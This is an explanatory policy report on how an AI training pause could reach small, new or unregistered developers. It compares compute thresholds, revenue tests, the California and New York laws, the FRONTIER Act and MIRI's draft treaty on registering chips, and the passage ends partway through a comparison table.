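# Enforcing an AI pause on small, new and unregistered developers

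## What a pause would ask of AI developers, and which of them are small or unknown

In an AI pause, developers stop or slow the training of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for some period. The pause can take the form of a treaty, a statute or a promise between companies. In 2026 the idea gained support inside the industry. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. They argue that competitive pressure keeps any laboratory from slowing down alone.

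An agreement between the leading companies would ease that pressure among them, but it would leave open what happens to a developer that none of them has heard of. This might be a company that opened last spring, a ten-person team on rented chips, a manufacturer that has quietly begun to train its own models, or someone who read the rule and decided to say nothing.

People disagree about how much this gap matters. Some would apply the pause only to the largest developers. Others want authorities to register the hardware, whoever owns it. A third group thinks nobody can police small labs at a tolerable cost. Each position depends on some way of telling a large training run from a small one.

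### Compute, thresholds and clusters

A pause needs a rule for deciding which training runs to stop. The natural criterion is the capability of the finished model, since capability is what people worry about. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits of this kind. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity (how well a model predicts the continuation of a text), together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Unknown developers pose a more basic difficulty, because somebody must have the model in hand to measure it, and by then much or all of the training is over.

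So most drafters fall back on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A developer can work out its compute before it starts. An outsider can estimate it from chips, electricity and invoices. The sum has four factors:

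training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run uses. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic (a low-precision format that trades accuracy for speed). At about 50% utilisation, it performs about 10^15 useful FLOP per second, which is the figure used in later sections.

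Take a company that rents 1,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

1,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 × (8.64 × 10^6) = 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP

One threshold under discussion in Washington is 10^25 FLOP. The investor David Sacks attributes it to a draft bill by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in a post reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft. The company with 1,000 chips is still just below the 10^25 threshold on day 100 and crosses it on day 116.

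A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days, which is 1,000 chips running for nearly four months or 10,000 chips for less than twelve days. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the final run costs about $7 million. Failed attempts, experiments, data and salaries are extra and can easily cost more than the run itself. Even so, a great many organisations could afford a budget of this order.

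The figure of 10^15 is higher than many developers achieve. Many teams still train in 16-bit arithmetic, where the H100's top speed is half as high, and many get less than 50% utilisation. At 16 bits and 40% utilisation, the same 1,000 chips would need about 289 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. An authority that counts H100s and multiplies by 10^15 will therefore usually overestimate how much computation their owner has done, which is probably better than underestimating it. Newer chips are faster, so they are usually counted in H100-equivalents, with a chip that does the work of two H100s counting as two.

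Some rules apply to clusters instead of training runs. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected well enough to work together on one training run. Clusters matter to an enforcer because they exist before the run starts. If a developer with 10,000 H100s has to report a run only when it passes 10^25 FLOP, the authority may not learn of it until it is nearly finished. A registration rule, which requires anyone who trains large models or owns large clusters to tell an authority, can apply months earlier. The rule may also limit what they do after registering. Chips that the authority doesn't know about are called hidden capacity.

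Compute is a proxy for capability, and algorithmic progress changes the relationship between them. As methods and data improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a run of 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP produces a better model each year. A threshold that nobody updates will let through models as capable as those it would once have stopped.

### Exempt, unaware or unwilling

Suppose a pause forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP and requires developers to register before they come near that amount. The company with 1,000 chips can end up outside this system in three ways. People often call it an "unregulated lab" in all three cases, but the cases require quite different responses.

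If our company stops training on day 100, it has broken no rule and owes nobody a report, even if it chose 100 days to stay under the threshold. More inspectors would find no violation. If its model turns out to be dangerous, only a lower threshold or a different measure would help. Drafters can also deliberately enlarge this exempt group by adding a test of company size, so that the rule covers only developers that exceed both the compute threshold and a set amount of AI revenue or research spending. Under such a test, our company could train well past day 116 and still be exempt.

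Or it may carry on to day 120, at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, without realising that the rule covers it. Perhaps nobody there follows AI legislation, or perhaps the team miscounted its compute. It might have left out a run that it had restarted, or built on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and counted only its own additions when the rule also counted the original training. Heavier penalties do very little to prevent this, because they cannot deter people who do not know they face them. Notifying developers does help. The authority can publicise the rule or impose a know-your-customer rule, which requires suppliers such as cloud companies to identify their customers and report some of them.

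The last possibility is that the company reaches day 120 knowing that it is in breach. It might have concealed the breach by renting from several cloud providers under several names or buying chips through middlemen, or it might have openly refused to stop. Both are non-compliance, but only concealment is a problem of detection. The authority already has an open refuser's name and address, so enforcement depends on whether it has the power and the will to act.

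From here on, an "unregistered developer" is one that a rule covers but that has not declared itself, whether through ignorance or by choice. The exempt company is not an unregistered developer, though its name is also missing from the register. It is hard to tell from a register how many developers a rule covers, because a short list could mean either that very few are covered or that many are covered and most have not declared themselves.

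### Who the small developers are

A "small" developer here is any organisation that trains large models but is not one of the few leading companies. The term refers to position in the field more than to money, and some small developers are very rich.

The richest small developers are new companies with a lot of funding and little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after he left OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product on sale. Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its first funding round that same year. A revenue test would not cover companies like these in their early years, though a test of research spending may. An authority would almost certainly know about both companies, given who runs them and how much the press writes about them.

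Small open-model teams are less famous but in a way easier to deal with, because they publish their work. Arcee AI, an American startup, released its large open-weight model Trinity Large in January 2026. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, gives away its Olmo models along with the training data and code. Anyone can learn from the release notes roughly what such a team trained and on how much hardware, which helps an authority decide whom to watch next time. But the notes come out when the training is finished and the parameters are already on other people's machines.

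Firms from other industries are probably the most likely to be covered by a pause without knowing it, at least in countries where they have no AI lawyers to warn them. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, released a large language model called LongCat-Flash in September 2025. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought thousands of AI chips for its trading research. Because companies can have ordinary business reasons to own such chips, a purchase order from a bank or a carmaker is weak evidence that the buyer means to train a general-purpose model. A size test that counts only AI revenue would also classify a very large company of this sort as small.

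Universities mostly fall on the exempt side, though not by a wide margin. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The team trained its larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). At six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb, the training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under two thirds of the 10^25 line. The run would have been hard to hide because it took place on a public supercomputer.

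Volunteer networks rely on distributed training, in which chips in several places work on one model over slower connections such as the internet. Late in 2024 the startup Prime Intellect coordinated contributors in several countries to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Nous Research, another American startup, has built a network called Psyche for the same purpose. By the same rule of thumb, INTELLECT-1 took less than a hundredth of 10^25 FLOP, so these networks have been exempt by a wide margin. If one of them crossed a threshold, it would be unclear who had to register. The coordinator owns few of the chips, and a contributor who lends eight of them may not know how large the whole run is. An authority could at least write to the offices of these two startups, which it could not do with a network that had no company behind it.

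All of these developers announced themselves through a funding round, a model release or a technical report. Nobody can give a current example of a developer that has hidden successfully, so a list of known small labs is weak evidence of how many unknown ones exist.

### The position in December 2026

No binding pause is in force. The closest thing to a joint commitment in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text of 29 September 2026. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. All six companies are large, and the heads of two other large companies, Microsoft and AMD, attended without signing. The signatories promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside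 auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. They did not promise to train more slowly. Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines (CNA, 2026). The internal team and the auditor are due by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, when the board committees should also have met. The accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, allows for these steps to become law later, but for now it places no obligations on developers that did not sign.

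Some leading companies have slowed down on their own. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the time would go into security and alignment (making models behave as people intend) and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. The essay in which he said this, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but outlines a law to slow the leading companies. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the Chinese companies kept their pace and the model came out six weeks later as a result, the delay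 would use up about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a sacrifice this is, even though Anthropic is one of the most closely watched AI companies in the world and announced the delay itself. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had perhaps just finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway.

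## The case for binding only the largest developers

Amodei wants Congress to slow the companies at the front of the field and leave everyone else mostly alone. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, take a similar view. ("Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable current models and the companies that train them.) People with this view expect new dangers to appear first in the most capable models, which only a handful of companies can afford to build. They think imposing duties on smaller developers would be expensive and would prevent very little harm.

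### Why start at the front

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei treats Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, as proof that frontier models can threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He thinks biological risks may follow soon. A smaller developer may well build a model with the same skills later, but by then software makers will have had some time to repair the flaws the first model could find. A rule that binds the leading developers therefore applies when defences are weakest. How much time software makers get depends on how far small labs trail the leaders.

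The cost of training keeps the number of leading developers small. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, puts the training compute of today's frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, the final training run alone would cost about $700 million. An authority that supervises five or six such companies can place staff inside each of them, while one that supervises five hundred would mostly have to rely on forms. Representative Scott Franklin, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, praises the FRONTIER Act for covering only "the handful of companies" at the top and sparing startups.

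The duties burden a small firm more than a large one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists those in the legislative framework that Anthropic released in June 2026. A covered developer would have to publish a safety framework, describe its high-risk models in system cards, issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. Much of this work is the same at a company of any size. If it occupied five people full-time, that would be 0.1% of the staff at a lab with 5,000 employees and half of a ten-person team.

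Outside evaluators can cost far more than that. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. That is $200 million a year, a tenth of Thinking Machines Lab's first funding round. A smaller company would presumably sign a smaller contract, but it would still have to find an evaluator with the right skills.

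There is also a legal argument for regulating companies rather than individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that developers now combine several models with other software, and that the risks depend partly on this software and on the computing power used to run the whole system. A law that covers only how a developer trained one model will miss much of this, and its criteria may soon be out of date. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole businesses, partly because their products change quickly. These are good reasons to regulate a large developer as a whole company, but they do much less to show that a small one is safe.

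### Whom Amodei would cover

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei denies that he wants to burden smaller companies. In a passage quoted by Hot Air, he writes that the regulation he has supported applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, summarises him as wanting a law for frontier companies only, but his word "disproportionately" would allow some duties on other companies.

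Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the hurdles for young companies that do not work at the frontier. In the June essay, he explains that Anthropic had long asked only for transparency rules because laws written before the risks were clear could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules on frontier models. The worry about pointless paperwork would still apply to companies whose models are well behind.

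Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A compute cap would forbid training runs above a certain size, however careful the developer was. Under his proposal, a qualified agency would set capability levels and the safety measures each requires. He names CAISSI, the AI safety body at the American standards agency NIST, as a candidate. The agency would stop a company from training or deploying a model that was too capable for the precautions around it, but the company could continue if it improved those precautions enough. He gives no values for the thresholds.

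A capability threshold works for companies that already have evaluators inside them, but the law must first pick out which other developers to test, probably by their compute or spending. Anthropic's June framework covered developers that passed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and had either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The company proposed reviewing these criteria at least once a year and eventually moving to capability-based ones, because it expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall.

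According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei also argues, in connection with the White House accord, that everyone may be at risk if even one company goes back on its voluntary commitments. He therefore wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine. It is not obvious how this fits with exempting most of the industry, since the one careless company could be a small one.

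The two claims are compatible as long as small companies cannot build a model dangerous enough to matter. In the passage, Amodei seems to be targeting the leading companies, since he writes, as quoted on the blog thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But small companies become more likely to build a dangerous model as training gets cheaper, which Anthropic itself expects. The November essay even refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Once a small company can build a model as dangerous as those that justify the law today, Amodei's argument fully applies to it. The comparison with aviation also favours lighter duties over a complete exemption, because regulators certify small aircraft too, under simpler rules than those for airliners.

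### Agreements without a law

The leading companies could also bind themselves. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, wrote that it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same terms, and each would have to be able to check the others. A small developer far from the frontier is not one of these labs, so its refusal to pause would not release Anthropic from the pledge.

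Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, calls such a promise one "that never has to be kept", because some rival will always refuse. This is a fair worry, and it gets worse as more labs have to agree. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab independently had a 90% chance of complying. All of five labs would then comply about 59% of the time, and all of twenty about 12%. Real labs watch each other, so their choices are not independent, but a pact that requires everyone to join is still likely to take a long time to start. A pact limited to a few leaders is easier to start but leaves more developers outside, and Anthropic concedes that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could make everyone less safe.

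Antitrust law makes even a small pact difficult in the United States. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the parties' motives, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause closely resembles such an agreement, because rivals agree not to develop or release products.

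The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until it is safe to continue. If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. The risk is high if the labs sign a formal agreement, and somewhere in between if each lab contracts separately with a common auditor, since one lab's failed test would still hold back the others. Commitments, notices, checks and penalties make a pause more credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

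Safety may not be much of a defence against an antitrust claim. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the purpose of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient toward a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a company would have to risk years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei also thinks the companies would need an antitrust exemption from the US government to coordinate.

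An exemption would protect the members of a pact but give them no power over companies that had not joined. Members could try to pressure an outsider, for instance by agreeing to avoid cloud providers that rent chips to it, but that would look like a group boycott, which carries its own antitrust risks. The employees' petition for an international framework avoids this problem only if governments turn the framework into law.

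A statute solves more of the problem. Companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring, so Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. Amodei similarly preferred regulation in his September essay because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He was writing about American frontier companies. A small American developer below the size threshold would remain free to continue, as would a Chinese developer of any size.

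### Where the state laws draw the line

California, New York and Illinois have already had to decide which AI developers their laws cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of them imposes a pause, but anyone drafting a pause would face the same choice about coverage and would probably start from existing definitions.

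California's SB 53 classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes to the model. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any source counts, so a carmaker above that threshold that trained such a model would qualify as large even if it had never sold any AI.

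The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report it.

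New York revised its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's definitions closely, with the same thresholds of 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and register with a new state office. An earlier version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, which would have been a better test for a company funded by investors rather than revenue.

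Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315 and the other two laws. For a young company, it matters whether the size test counts revenue or spending.

### A rich company with no revenue

Suppose a two-year-old company has raised $3 billion, has no revenue, and spends $800 million a year on AI research. It trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 120 days, using about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Renting the chips costs about $72 million, or 2.4% of the money it has raised.

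In California this company is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it owes the state no safety framework or summaries of internal risk. It must publish the basic information only if it releases the model. If it keeps the model for its own research, the state may hear nothing until there is an incident. The company is also under less pressure to report, because SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply to large frontier developers. In New York it again has only the lighter duties and does not have to register. Illinois would also treat it as small if the state's size test counts only revenue.

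The federal proposals would have different results. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and that its sponsors are rewriting the part on state laws. The version introduced in July has no revenue floor for its basic duties.

| Rule | Compute test | Size test for heavier duties | What the example company owes |
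|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | above 10^26 | revenue above $500 million | basic publication on release, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | above 10^26 | revenue above $500 million | the same, with a 72-hour deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | above 10^26 | revenue of $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion over 36 months | transparency and incident reports |
| Anthropic's June framework | above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | nothing, until it spends $200 million more a year |

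The company has already spent $1.6 billion in two years, which is enough to meet the spending test for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. But the tier also has a revenue test, and the company has no revenue, so it avoids the tier's required framework, yearly audit and registration. Anthropic's framework applies to developers that meet either a spending or a revenue test. The company falls outside it for now, but once its research spending passed $1 billion a year, it would have the same obligations as Anthropic, even if it had sold nothing.

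A size test may therefore encourage a new company to grow without much supervision. A revenue test also takes effect late. If the company's revenue for the year first passed $500 million at the end of March 2027, California would not treat it as large until January 2028. In those nine months, it could complete two more runs of 10^26 FLOP on its 10,000 chips. It could also stay just under the thresholds by delaying sales or stopping a run early. It would gain little by splitting into several firms, because the revenue tests count affiliates together.

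Supporters of a size test have some good replies. They can use spending as an alternative to revenue, attach basic duties to compute alone, as the FRONTIER Act does, or let an authority add companies by name. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the European Union has lower thresholds than most American bills and can directly designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act has an emergency power with a similar purpose. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier developer's work on a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

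These changes would deal with the rich company in the example, which investors and journalists already know about, but would do less about a developer nobody has noticed. An official cannot designate a model without knowing it exists, and every test of compute or spending initially relies on the developer's own reports.

### Who gains from the line

Many critics think Anthropic wants regulation to shut out rivals. The American Conservative predicts an AI cartel, with rules so onerous that only rich, established companies could comply. Hot Air adds that the outside evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. Amodei does have an interest in the result, and an evaluator's independence needs checking whoever proposes the law. But a rule that exempts small companies and burdens Anthropic is poorly suited to keeping small companies out. Whether a rule does both depends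 on its text, especially the thresholds.

The critics have a stronger case here. Sacks warns in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St. that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A training run at the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million today and will get cheaper as chips improve. Many startups could cross the threshold within a few years, though most of them will not be covered if the bill keeps the size test from Anthropic's June framework. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would give startups more room but would also exempt models that are more capable. Regular review of the threshold would help, though each review would give the large companies another chance to lobby.

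Critics disagree about whether the large companies want strict rules. Diario TI reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, sees Anthropic's lobbying as aimed at minimal oversight. An established company could gain from weak rules that override stricter state laws, even if the weak rules don't affect its smaller rivals.

Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, accepts that the bill spares small labs its heaviest duties, but warns that companies that grow past the threshold may find too few qualified assessors. If only three firms could do the work and each appointment took nine months, a growing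 company might run short of money while it waited. To guard against this, the bill would require a yearly government review of the assessor market.

Automation might make compliance cheaper. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier have suggested that AI systems could take over much of the work, and that a legislature could delay a requirement until automated tools bring the cost of meeting it below a set amount. A small lab might use such tools to record its training compute, search its logs for incidents and draft reports. In the ten-person team above, compliance might then take half of one person's time instead of five people's.

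Cheap compliance tools seem realistic for record-keeping but much less so for judging whether a model is dangerous. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons takes specialists, and someone has to check their results. thezvi doubts that a regulator could write requirements for risk reports that a large company would find hard to game, and a cheap tool could make empty reports easier to produce. If the tools did work well, cost would no longer be a strong reason to exempt small firms, and the case for exempting them would depend mainly on whether they can build dangerous models.

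## The case for registering the hardware, whoever owns it

A developer can stay off a register by not reporting itself, but it cannot train a large model without chips, and very few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Supporters of hardware registration would therefore track the chips. If an authority knows where every large cluster is and can check what it is computing, it does not have to guess which companies might be dangerous.

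*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed plan of this kind, written as a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either could veto its decisions. A technical body would do the daily work. The halt could last for decades, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

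According to MIRI's *Summary*, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone, anywhere, builds a superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, it hardly matters whether the builder has ten employees or 5,000, and the draft has no revenue or spending test.

### The training thresholds

The draft bans any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring, while smaller runs require neither. The draft also bans post-training, which means further training of a finished model, starting at 10^23 FLOP. It counts all training of models that predate the treaty as post-training. At the rental price assumed earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 and 10^22 FLOP about $7,000.

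Some of the small developers described earlier would have run into these limits. Training Apertus, the Swiss university model, took more than six times the banned amount of computation. INTELLECT-1, which volunteers trained over the internet, used less than the banned amount but would have needed approval. Low-precision arithmetic would not have helped either team, because the draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

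MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the thresholds are so low. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and MIRI thinks this calls for caution, just as a driver in fog should brake if he knows there is a cliff ahead. MIRI also imagines the treaty taking effect only after one or two years, when developers will get more out of the same compute. Like Amodei, MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly and uses compute only as a proxy. It calls the result a gamble, because 10^24 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty starts.

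Existing models would stay legal. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The technical body could also exempt activities it considered safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology.

### What a ten-person lab would have to do

A lab of ten people might own 64 H100s, in eight servers in a rented room. At the paper's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips are worth about $2 million. The lab might adapt open-weight models for law firms and train a few small models of its own.

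Much of the adaptation work could go on as before. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Apertus, the lab could train an existing model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 billion tokens without telling anyone. With approval, it could train on up to about 240 billion tokens, which is far more text than most law firms own.

Training its own models would be more difficult, since 64 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in less than two days. Before any run above that size, the authorities would need the lab's training code, all its training data and an estimate of the compute. The technical body's staff would have supervised access to the data, under rules against copying it. An American and a Chinese inspector would then have to visit the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or ask for changes. The lab could use only training methods on an approved list. It would have to hand over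 copies of the model on request, both during training and at the end, and the technical body could order a pause if the model's behaviour looked worrying.

This is a lot of procedure for a run that may cost $7,000. Running continuously, the 64 chips could complete about 200 such runs a year, so a few dozen labs of this kind could keep a large inspectorate busy. The power to exempt whole classes of safe work, or to presume approval for them, might matter more to small labs than the exact thresholds.

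The draft also covers the chips themselves, in any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Three servers with eight H100s each would qualify if they were in the same building. Member states would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and list them in a register with their locations and serial numbers, which they would update at least every 90 days. A large data centre could stay in place under its present owner. The ten-person lab would probably have to send its servers to a bigger site and use them remotely. It could not keep them by spreading four sets of 16 chips around its employees' homes, because the draft forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid the rule.

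At the new site, inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would show whether the chips were training a new model or only running an existing one. The lab would declare its workloads, and the technical body could rerun some of them to check the declaration. If the technical body could not establish what the chips were doing, they would have to stay switched off. The lab would also need permission to transfer a chip, and would normally have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified that it was destroyed.

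Buying more chips would be fairly simple inside the coalition, where sales would carry a presumption of approval, while sales to outside buyers would carry a presumption of denial. Officials would track each new AI chip from the factory, through testing, packaging and sale, to its installation in a declared facility.

A lab that rents its chips would avoid most of these tasks, because the cloud company would deal with the register and the inspectors. The design is strongest against unregistered developers who rent, because an authority that monitors the data centre can notice a large training run without having heard of the customer. Even a lab that had never read the treaty would probably hear about it from its cloud provider before it went far over a limit. The warning would help the lab, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying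 to build superintelligence.

### A week or two years

A cluster of exactly 16 H100s falls outside the chip rule and may stay unmonitored. At 10^15 useful FLOP per second per chip, it performs 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. The last column below uses the less favourable assumptions introduced earlier.

| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100s | Time at 16 bits and 40% utilisation |
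|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | ban on post-training | 72 days | 181 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | ban on new training | 2 years | 5 years |

Training a banned model from scratch on an unmonitored cluster would take a very long time, but a team using one could exceed the approval threshold within a week.

The duty to report applies to every run above 10^22 FLOP, wherever it takes place, but nothing in the chip rule would alert the authority to a run on 16 chips. Scher and colleagues admit that it would be "feasible for people to use undeclared chips to reach the bottom threshold". The draft offers some indirect help. Member states would make "reasonable efforts" to watch chip sales, and whistleblowers would get protection and, if needed, asylum. States could also demand short-notice inspections of a suspected site, but at most 20 a year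 in any one country and only if the United States and China both agreed. States are unlikely to use one of these inspections on two servers in an office, though a country's own police could search the place under domestic law.

For small clusters, then, the approval rule depends on honest declaration, much like the laws in the previous section. The authors accept this because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far looked harmless. If a run of that size went undeclared, the technical body would lose information it needs to adjust the thresholds, about what people can now do with little compute. The run itself would be dangerous only if someone had found much better training methods.

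Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit for a new model, which is reassuring, but they could exceed the post-training limit in about ten weeks. A team could download one of the strongest open-weight models from before the treaty and train it further than the treaty allows, without owning a cluster that it had to register. The post-training limit is meant to prevent such large modifications of models that are already public. For an unmonitored cluster to need two years to exceed that limit as well, the chip limit would have to be lowered to one or two H100s.

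The 16-chip limit applies to each cluster separately, so someone could own many small clusters and link them over the internet. The draft forbids such a network, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) treats this as a loophole in practice and adds a memory limit to the definition of a cluster.

### Other treaty proposals

Several other groups have proposed hardware limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found compute thresholds in four, including the MIRI draft. The other three are *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) and the "Pause Button" paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The first two would license developers above one compute level and ban training above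 a higher one.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* state their hardware limits in FLOP per second. The MIRI draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 10^15, and the table uses that figure to convert the limits into numbers of H100s. If a regulator used the chip's 8-bit speed instead, each limit would equal half as many H100s.

| Proposal | Training that needs approval or a licence | Banned training | Clusters to register or license | Banned clusters |
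|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | above 10^22 FLOP | above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | above 16 H100s | none |
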